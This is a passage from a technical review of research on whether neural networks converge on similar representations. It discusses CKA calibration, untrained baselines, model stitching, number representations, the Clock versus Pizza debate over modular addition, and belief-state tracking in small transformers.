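The layers with the highest chance score may not be the ones that are most alike when the inputs correspond, so the calibrated score can fall even when the best layer's similarity rises. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.50 and a different layer sets the threshold at 0.20. The calibrated score is 0.375. If a larger model's best layer scores 0.55, but the other layer raises the threshold to 0.35, the calibrated score is only about 0.31.

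Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA score with the vision models. A value of 1 means the score always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
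| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held in Pythia, the only family in which the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers, or only last layers, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

The results from Shi and colleagues also do not show that global convergence is real. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score should have avoided the problem, as they predicted, but the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed.

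Even the trend that survived calibration can depend on how the activations are prepared, a choice that has nothing to do with what the models learned. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first step and only scaled the vectors, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

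The number of inputs also has a large effect on nearest-neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues increased the set from 256 pictures to 16,384, listing ten neighbours for each picture, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. In a larger set, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so models must make finer distinctions to agree on them. The overlap between copies of one language model with different random starts barely changed as the set grew. Vision and language models appear to agree on coarse similarities, while copies of the same model also agree on fine ones.

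*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests why models would agree more about which items are neighbours than about the exact distances between them. If models represent an object as a combination of its attributes, two photographs of dogs on beaches will be close in any model that represents dogs and beaches. The exact distance depends on the weight each model gives each attribute, which can vary with architecture and training. The paper also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, as one would expect if limited data added noise to the representations.

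There is strong evidence that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would produce, and reasonable evidence that better models share more. They do not share exact distances, and nobody has settled whether their global similarity increases with capability. Shared neighbours are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than a shared geometry would be, because many different representations can have the same neighbours.

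### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling corrects for chance similarity, but not for similarity that existed before training. Researchers also need to compare untrained networks to find out how much of the similarity comes from learning.

Usama and Chang (2026) made this comparison in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a study of 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems testing mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. Average CKA between models was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. Nearest-neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. They infer that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes the models less alike.

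Usama and Chang then divided the problems by how many of 14 models answered correctly. CKA was 0.897 on the hardest problems and 0.830 on the easiest. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they cannot solve, so they differ less from one another. They also compared layers before and after the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models process their inputs in similar ways but do not reason in similar ways.

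The results don't establish this conclusion, for several reasons:

- **They did not calibrate CKA.** There were only 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, while models of this size typically have thousands of units in a layer. The chance level could therefore be high, and it could differ between the two groups. CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, but wide networks can score close to 1 on five inputs even if they are unrelated.
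- **The comparison with untrained models depends on the layers.** The average for trained models was 0.612, but their middle layers scored 0.944, which is higher than the untrained average.
- **Mathematics showed the opposite pattern.** CKA was 0.76 on hard mathematics problems and 0.89 on easy ones. For common sense, the difference between hard and easy problems was only 0.007. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must work similarly. This would fit the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the results.
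- **Late layers may differ for other reasons.** These layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies. Two models could solve a problem in the same way and still represent their next tokens differently.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models used the information they shared. They trained a classifier on one model's activity to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied the classifier to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activity changed 1.5 per cent of its answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. But the classifier had found little shared information. A signal that predicts whether an answer will be right also may not be a step in working out that answer, so the experiment might have given the same result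 even if the two models used the same algorithm.

The study shows that a raw CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 is not, on its own, evidence that two models have learned the same thing. It does not compare the models' algorithms, so it cannot show that they reason differently.

A smaller study suggests that whether untrained models look more alike than trained ones depends on the similarity score. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, a model of a different design, on pairs of related words. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.8 before training and below 0.02 after. Nearest-neighbour overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few very large activations that dominate the trained models' vectors. Such activations cannot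 fully explain Usama and Chang's results, because they found lower neighbour overlap after training as well. The two studies used different models and inputs, and it is unclear which difference matters.

### Features that hardly affect the score

Even a well-calibrated score gives more weight to some parts of a representation than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input. The easy feature could be computed with a weighted sum, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear rule. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

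Most similarity scores treat variance as a measure of importance. Suppose that two networks represent the same easy feature with a variance of 50, and that each also represents a hard feature, different from the other's, with a variance of 5. If the three features are unrelated and there is nothing else in the layer, linear CKA is

50² / (50² + 5²) ≈ 0.99

The networks look almost identical by this score, although half of what they compute is different. If all the features had the same variance, the score would be 0.5.

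Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks, using representational similarity analysis, which also compares how networks relate pairs of inputs. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks that had learned the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs. The networks with the highest similarity scores were therefore not the ones that computed the most similar functions.

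One cause is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, they can divide up the inputs differently when computing XOR, and no linear map converts one of the resulting representations into another. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on a hard task but represent it differently.

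Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is a more extreme case. The intermediate states look random to anyone without the key, even though the calculation is exact. The visible arrangement of a system's states therefore need not resemble its computation, and this point doesn't depend on brains or language models encrypting their activity.

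### The same function with different representations

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom a two-layer linear network has. A simple example shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose that a network adds the activities of two hidden units to produce its output:

| Input | Original hidden activity | After multiplying the first unit by 10 | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
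| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |

The second network gives the same outputs because it also divides the first unit's outgoing weight by 10. But A's nearest neighbour has changed from B to C. In a larger network, Braun and colleagues could choose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

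The example also shows why noise in the weights limits this freedom. An error of 0.01 in the first unit's outgoing weight changes the output for B by 0.01 in the original network, but by 0.1 in the altered one. Keeping the weights as small as possible also limits the freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that in solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data completely determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer.

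Shi and colleagues tested a related prediction on linear autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of networks matched on neighbours, distances or CKA to the required accuracy, however much data they had. With the penalty, pairs matched reliably once they had 4,096 examples.

Image-recognition networks had more similar representations than Shi and colleagues expected. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on which images were neighbours, even without a penalty on large weights. Ordinary training may therefore often produce similar representations even when the task does not require them.

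### Recovering a known architecture

One way to judge a similarity score is to test it where the right answer is known. Han, Poggio and Cheung raised this issue for models of the brain in *System identification of neural systems: If we got it right, would we know?* (2023). A researcher could replace the brain with an artificial network of known architecture, then check whether other networks with that architecture score highest. If they don't, a high score between a network and a real brain would be little reason to prefer that network's architecture.

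The comparisons by Cárdenas Piepereit are a small test of this kind. Three of his four models, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, process text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 he examined processes it in both directions. CKA separated the two designs, with scores of 0.16 to 0.42 among the first three models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Nearest-neighbour overlap had the more sensible untrained baseline in this study, but it did not separate the designs, with scores of 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the choice of score could have changed a researcher's conclusion about whether architecture matters.

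### What later layers do with a representation

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similarity alone cannot settle what a representation stands for. Suppose a pattern of activity appears when a network processes an image of a dog, but also when it processes an image of a horse in poor light. The pattern might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. Finding the same pattern in a second network would not show which is right. Many philosophers would look at how the rest of the system uses the pattern, for example whether it leads the system to treat the horse as a dog.

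Model stitching tests whether the back half of one network can use the output of another network's front half, but it can succeed even when the two networks rely on very different cues, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They also stitched networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into networks that recognise handwritten digits or photographs.

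What the stitching layer can learn makes the result for noise less strange. Suppose the noise forms ten clusters, one for each digit. The stitching layer can learn to move the first cluster to the region that the back half classifies as 0, the second to the region it classifies as 1, and so on. The hybrid then gives correct answers, although the noise contains no information about the digits' shapes. Successful stitching may therefore show only that the front half separates the right categories.

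*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to invariances, which are the changes in an input that a network ignores. One network might recognise bananas by their shape and another by their colour. Most bananas are both curved and yellow, so ordinary photographs would not reveal the difference, but a blue banana would. The paper also proposes a stricter way to train the stitching layer, which requires the activity in the later layers to match what the back network would normally produce, rather than requiring only the right final answer.

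Stitching results are also partly related to similarity scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network using kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. So when two networks already have high alignment, a successful stitch may add less evidence than it seems to.

Cárdenas Piepereit tried a more direct intervention by moving a single activation from one language model into another. He first trained a small network to convert the middle-layer activity of one model into that of a second. He then checked whether the converted activity for a question was closest, out of 20 candidates, to the second model's own activity for that question. The conversion succeeded 45 to 50 per cent of the time among the three left-to-right models, but only 5 per cent of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which is the rate expected from guessing.

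He then gave the second model the prompt "Answer:", replaced its activity at the end of the prompt with the converted activity, and let it generate up to 25 tokens. He counted the transfer as a success if the model's representation of the resulting text was closest to its representation of the original question. As a control, he inserted the converted activity for a different question.

| Transfer | Found the right question among 20 | Text matched the question | Text matched the question in the control |
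|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The activity matched about equally well in all three cases, but it affected the output as intended in only one. Even in that case, the model usually wrote about a related subject instead of answering the question. For example, when the original question was about the square of 9, the model wrote about the area of a triangle, and when it was about the number of wheels on a bicycle, the model wrote about how many legs animals have.

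The positive result is also fragile, with seven successes in 30 trials that covered only ten questions, three attempts at each. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the failures with Mistral could be due to its size, its lack of instruction training, the compression of its weights or the choice of layer, so they do not necessarily mean that it uses its representations differently. The experiment does show that matching activity does not guarantee a successful transfer.

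### Numbers in language models

Language models' representations of numbers converge at one level but not at another. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a Fourier transform to find regularly repeating patterns in the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. Every model tested had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, whether it was a transformer, a recurrent network or an older method that learns one vector for each word. A period of 10 means that something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does.

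This looks like evidence that all the models have learned about last digits. To check, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the last digit from a number's vector. They trained the first three systems in this table on the same text and, for comparison, also represented each number just by how often it appears in that text. A score of 0 is chance, and 100 is perfect:

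| System | Pattern with a period of 10 | Score for reading the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number | Yes | About 0 |

The LSTM's pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues proved that the repeating pattern is necessary for a linear probe to succeed but is not sufficient. Their proof uses an example in which the vector for a number is

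A × (last digit) + B × (remaining digits)

If A is 1 and B is 0.01, then 3, 13 and 23 become 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02, so numbers with the same last digit are close together. If B is 1 instead, 3, 12, 21 and 30 all become 3, so that value doesn't determine the last digit. The repeating pattern is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, not on how widely the values for each last digit spread around their average.

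The repeating pattern seems to come from how often people write each number. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping the frequencies the same, the pattern remained but the last digit could no longer be read from the model. Models needed training on numbers in their usual contexts to organise them by last digit. The transformer scored 45 when each sequence contained at most one number, compared with 85 for the original text, so relations between numbers also helped.

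Adding residual connections to the LSTM also made the last digit more readable, but changing the number of layers did not. When Fu and colleagues trained the transformers further on addition, the one first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on random numbers.

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers only on addition. The models handled numbers in blocks of up to three digits. In sums with numbers of up to nine digits, a block often overflows. For example, 700 + 600 gives a block of 300 and carries a one, so the model has to compute remainders after division by 1,000. All the models trained on these sums developed the same patterns, and the probe could read last digits almost perfectly. When sums never went above 999, no block overflowed, and the patterns varied with the random starting weights and the training method. This fits the contravariance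 principle, since the more demanding task made the models more alike.

The number system determined which remainders the models represented. Probes could read the remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10 from models that added in base 10, and for division by 3, 5 and 15 from models that added in base 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 being a power of 2, so the task does not divide into smaller independent remainder problems as it does in base 10 or 15.

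## Modular addition: one algorithm or two?

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (10 + 3 = 1), is one of the few tasks for which researchers have described the intermediate steps of trained networks in detail. They disagree about whether two slightly different transformers do it the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that changing how a transformer uses attention can change the algorithm it learns. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, replied that both designs learn the same algorithm.

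Both groups trained networks on addition modulo 59, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 is 70, which leaves 11. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible input pairs and kept only the networks that answered all the others correctly, so the networks they compared compute the same function.

### Numbers on a circle

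A network starts with no information about the order of the 59 numbers. Each is a separate symbol, and the network has to learn a vector for it. In many trained networks, these vectors form circles. On each circle, the number a has the position

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets the step between consecutive numbers. With a step of 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. With a step of 17, the number 1 is 17 places after 0, and 2 is another 17 places on. A network usually has several circles with different steps, each in its own two dimensions of the vectors.

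Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, attribute the circles to the symmetry of the task and the penalty on large weights. Spreading the answers over many dimensions would separate them slightly better but need much larger weights. The output weights therefore settle into a circle, and training then pulls the number vectors into the same plane. This simplicity bias makes separately trained networks alike, as supporters of convergence would predict.

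Not all networks learn circles, though. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circular vectors, as did 6 to 12 per cent of transformers with two to four layers. Both algorithms in dispute start from circles, but some of the remaining transformers arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has fully explained how those networks add.

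### Clock and Pizza

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock. It represents each number as an angle and adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 on the clock.

A network stores the coordinates of each point rather than its angle, so it has to add angles with the identities

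cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The number 10 has coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 has coordinates (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. Each identity multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, so Clock needs multiplication.

Pizza, the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues proposed, averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre:

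| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Doubled | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 195° | 390°, or 30° | 0.97 |

Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza, and the network only has to determine which pair contains the midpoint.

Doubling an angle requires treating opposite directions alike, as an absolute value does. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At both 15° and 195°, it is 0.71, while cos 2t is 0.87. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Real networks use many more units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that each unit adds something like one narrow rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and that together the units double the angle accurately.

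Both algorithms end by giving every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre. The correct answers are 8, 10 and 12, but the midpoint is the same for all three pairs, so Pizza cannot use it to determine the answer.

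With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had circles with steps of 17, 3 and 44. On the first circle, two numbers that differ by 26 have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre, so that circle contributes almost nothing to the scores for that pair. On the other two circles, the midpoint is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, so they can supply the answer. The network had also learned a weaker circle with a step of 34, on which the same two numbers are neighbours. Such extra circles helped early in training but made little difference by the end.

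### The original evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues' Model A is a one-layer transformer with constant attention. It gives the two numbers fixed, equal weights, so its attention can only add their vectors. Model B has standard attention, whose weights depend on the inputs. Since attention multiplies these weights by vectors that also depend on the inputs, it can produce the products that Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A runs Pizza and Model B runs Clock, mainly on the basis of these measurements:

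| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's vector and to the same change in the second's. The effects are equal in Pizza, where only the average of the vectors matters, but usually differ in Clock, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other. However, Model A's attention adds the two vectors with equal weights, so its gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever its later layers did with the sum. Model B's low value is more informative because it shows that the network treats its two inputs differently.

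Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means distance explains almost all the variation, as in Pizza, and a value near 1 means it explains almost none.

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle of Model A at a time and compared its scores with the two formulas. Pizza explained about 99 per cent of the variance and Clock about 75 per cent. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found that when either formula is used to generate artificial scores, the other explains 81 per cent of the variance. Clock's 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Model A partly runs Clock, and a high figure for one formula would mean little without the other for comparison.

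Keeping only one circle also allowed a more direct test, because other circles could no longer help with nearly opposite numbers. Model A's accuracy then fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, as expected for Pizza, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on distance. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4 per cent accuracy and Model B 100 per cent. This is the best evidence for two algorithms, because changing the networks made them fail in different ways.

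Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between the two designs, mixing constant and standard attention in proportions set by an "attention rate", from 0 for Model A to 1 for Model B. At a width of 128, low rates usually produced Pizza and high rates Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to switch to Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that greater width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention.

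Some networks had intermediate measurements, possibly because they used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues also found a network with a width of 1,024 and fully standard attention that met their definition of Pizza. Standard attention therefore allows Clock without requiring it. The algorithm seems to depend on which operations are relatively easy for the network, not only on which are possible, as we would expect if the objection from architecture is right.

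### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined an earlier stage of the computation, the weighted sums that enter the first ReLU layer. They grouped the layer's units by the circle each responds to and analyzed each group's weighted sums. If attention had already added the angles, as in Zhong and colleagues' account of Clock, pairs of input numbers with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. In Pizza, the midpoints should fill a disc.

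They found a disc in both networks, including a Clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection. Two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in each group. The same was true of a simpler network that has no attention and just adds the two vectors.

The disc follows from the form of the units. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a "simple neuron", whose weighted sum is

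cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which set the values of a and b to which the unit responds most. If both phases equal φ, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two brackets are twice the midpoint's coordinates. Together, the units in the group represent only a position on the disc, however many units there are and whatever φ is for each.

If the two phases vary independently, the group represents four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give the positions of a and b on separate circles, and all such pairs of positions together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that concatenate the two vectors, placing one after the other instead of adding them. Four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variance.

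They proved that, under mild conditions on the phases, a group of simple neurons almost always forms either a disc or a torus. Clock's circle is impossible, so they conclude that Clock does not arise in practice. But the theorem excludes Clock largely by assumption, because a simple neuron adds a term that depends on a to a term that depends on b, while Clock needs the product of two such terms. Whether Clock occurs in trained networks therefore depends on how well real units fit the simple-neuron formula.

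The fit is good in most cases. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replaced the first-layer units with simple neurons in networks trained under many settings. The networks often kept full accuracy. This is stronger evidence of a good fit than the share of variance explained, because activity with little variance can still affect the answers.

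Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. Units with equal phases should respond most when the two numbers are the same. In networks with either kind of attention, most units did, and the patterns for the two kinds of attention were far closer to each other than to the pattern for concatenated inputs.

### What the original measurements detect

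Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance detect unequal phases rather than a separate algorithm. Networks that add the vectors have equal phases and scored at the Pizza end of both measures. Networks that concatenate them have unequal phases and scored at the other end, even though they form a torus rather than Clock's circle. Transformers scored in between, and those with standard attention covered a wide range. Neither measure always separated the two kinds of attention.

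This makes high distance irrelevance weaker evidence for Clock, but the two designs still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured a distance of 0.77 between the two designs' distributions of gradient symmetry, which they label a very strong difference in their table. For distance irrelevance it was only 0.21. The two kinds of attention therefore lead to different networks on average, although individual networks overlap.

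The networks with standard attention also show a trace of multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer units have an extra term that depends on the sum of the inputs, as Clock requires. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to make every unit work this way. In a short companion piece, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, they say that both designs contain both patterns, with Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the scores.

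The two sides partly use the same names for different things. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by how the scores depend on distance, because different internal circuits can produce that dependence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks by the shape of the activity in the first layer. A network could have a disc in its first layer and still produce scores that hardly depend on distance. Yip and colleagues found something like this in supposed Pizza models, whose overall scores were closer to Clock's. These models used additional frequencies, twice the main ones, to compensate where Pizza fails.

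The single-circle test is harder to explain away. If Model B's first layer represented only a disc, the model should have had some difficulty with nearly opposite numbers, as Model A did. Perhaps the small extra terms are enough to prevent this, or later steps can read a midpoint even very close to the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not report repeating the test. Removing the extra terms from a network with standard attention, then testing one circle at a time, would help show whether the multiplication matters.

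### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that remainders for smaller divisors can identify a number. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

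This method cannot work exactly for 59, which is prime and has no smaller divisors to use. But each circle provides an approximate clue, because it gives high scores to the right answer and to any numbers close to it on that circle. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another. In the network with steps of 17, 3 and 44, for example, we can compare the right answer with one that is 7 too large, using Clock's formula for simplicity:

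| | Step of 17 | Step of 3 | Step of 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer 7 too large | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The first circle barely separates the two answers, but the total does so easily.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to separate the answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For the modulus of 59 used here, their bound shows that four circles with random steps give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than 0.4. For a modulus of 5,900, eight circles give at least an even chance of a lead of 0.8. In trained networks, the number of circles grew roughly logarithmically with both kinds of attention and without attention.

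Networks also preferred steps that share a factor with the modulus when such steps were available, as they are for 66, which is closer to the exact theorem. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the inputs were an exception to the small number of circles. They used nearly every possible frequency, or about 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or learned vectors reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

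The shared algorithm is too coarse to decide between Clock and Pizza, because it specifies that several circles each narrow down the answer but not how a circle combines the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could do that step. They even place the shared solution at the top of Marr's three levels, above the level of algorithms. The shared algorithm still describes more than the networks' function, since a table of all 3,481 answers would also add correctly without any circles.

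### Where the networks differ

The answer to "one algorithm or two" changes with the amount of detail in the description:

| | Constant attention | Standard attention | Concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several circles narrow down the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shape in the first layer | Disc | Disc, with some extra terms for the sum | Torus |
| Dependence of the right answer's score on distance | Usually strong | Varies between networks | Weak |

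Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have shown that the two kinds of attention have the same main first-layer representation, but not that every later step is the same or that the extra terms are unimportant. Zhong and colleagues have shown that the designs often produce different scores and failures. They have not shown that standard attention carries out the full multiplication in Clock. The evidence fits a difference of degree between networks that mostly start with a disc better than it fits two entirely separate algorithms.

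The network with concatenated inputs is a clearer case of architecture affecting the solution. Its first layer could add the two vectors by giving both the same weights, which would form a disc, but training produced a torus. A disc loses most of the information about pairs of numbers whose positions are nearly opposite. The torus keeps both positions, so these pairs cause no special difficulty.

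Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same solution. They point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and that all the networks map a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers. But that map is modular addition in geometric form, so networks that share it compute the same function, though not necessarily by the same algorithm. They also say that the networks split the map into different intermediate stages. That makes adding and concatenating different algorithms, although both use circles in the same general way.

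Networks with the same architecture can also differ in finer detail. Sager and colleagues trained networks with concatenated inputs on addition modulo 31, using many different learning rules, which determine how errors change the weights. Every rule that produced good performance on new sums led to the same kind of periodic computation, and none led to Pizza. But the computation was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 first-layer units under a standard rule, and about 254 when the researchers equalised the size of the learning signal to each unit.

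This affected how the networks behaved after training. The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the more distributed ones were more robust when the researchers deleted units. The average CKA between networks trained with the standard rule from different starting weights was 0.57, compared with 0.69 between networks trained with the two different rules, so the score did not reflect the difference in how many units the networks used.

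## Tracking a hidden state: recurrent networks and transformers

Networks that do modular addition receive both numbers at once. In many other tasks, the right answer depends on a state that changes from step to step, such as which of three cups hides a ball after a series of swaps. The network has to infer this state. As with parity, a recurrent network can update it one input at a time, while a transformer has to process all its inputs in parallel.

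### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a simple source of such tasks. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained small transformers to predict the next token from a family of these models called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and two numbers determine its behaviour:

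- **x** is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. If x is 0.15, the state stays the same 70 per cent of the time.
- **α** is the probability that a state emits its own token. If α is 0.6, state 1 emits a 0 in 60 per cent of cases and each of the other tokens in 20 per cent.

The best possible predictor tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

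Bayes's rule gives the exact belief. Suppose that the first two tokens are both 0. The starting belief is one third for each state. After the first 0, we multiply these probabilities by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the chances that each state emits a 0, and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Before the second token the state may move, which changes the probabilities to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Multiplying and rescaling again gives about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. For a sequence of d tokens, the whole calculation is

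b = π T(z₁) T(z₂) … T(z_d) / N

where π is the starting belief, T(z) is a table of the probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting the token z, and N rescales the result.

The update is recursive, because the effect of a token depends on the belief before it. The first 0 raised the probability of state 1 by 0.27, but the second raised it by only 0.13. A recurrent network can follow this procedure directly, with one update per token. A one-layer transformer can't follow it directly, because it can't finish the first update before starting the second.

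### A sum instead of a recursion

Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention in a one-layer transformer computes a different quantity, which they call a constrained belief update. It starts from π and adds a separate correction for each past token:

r = π + the sum over all tokens of (1 − 3x)ⁿ × c(z)

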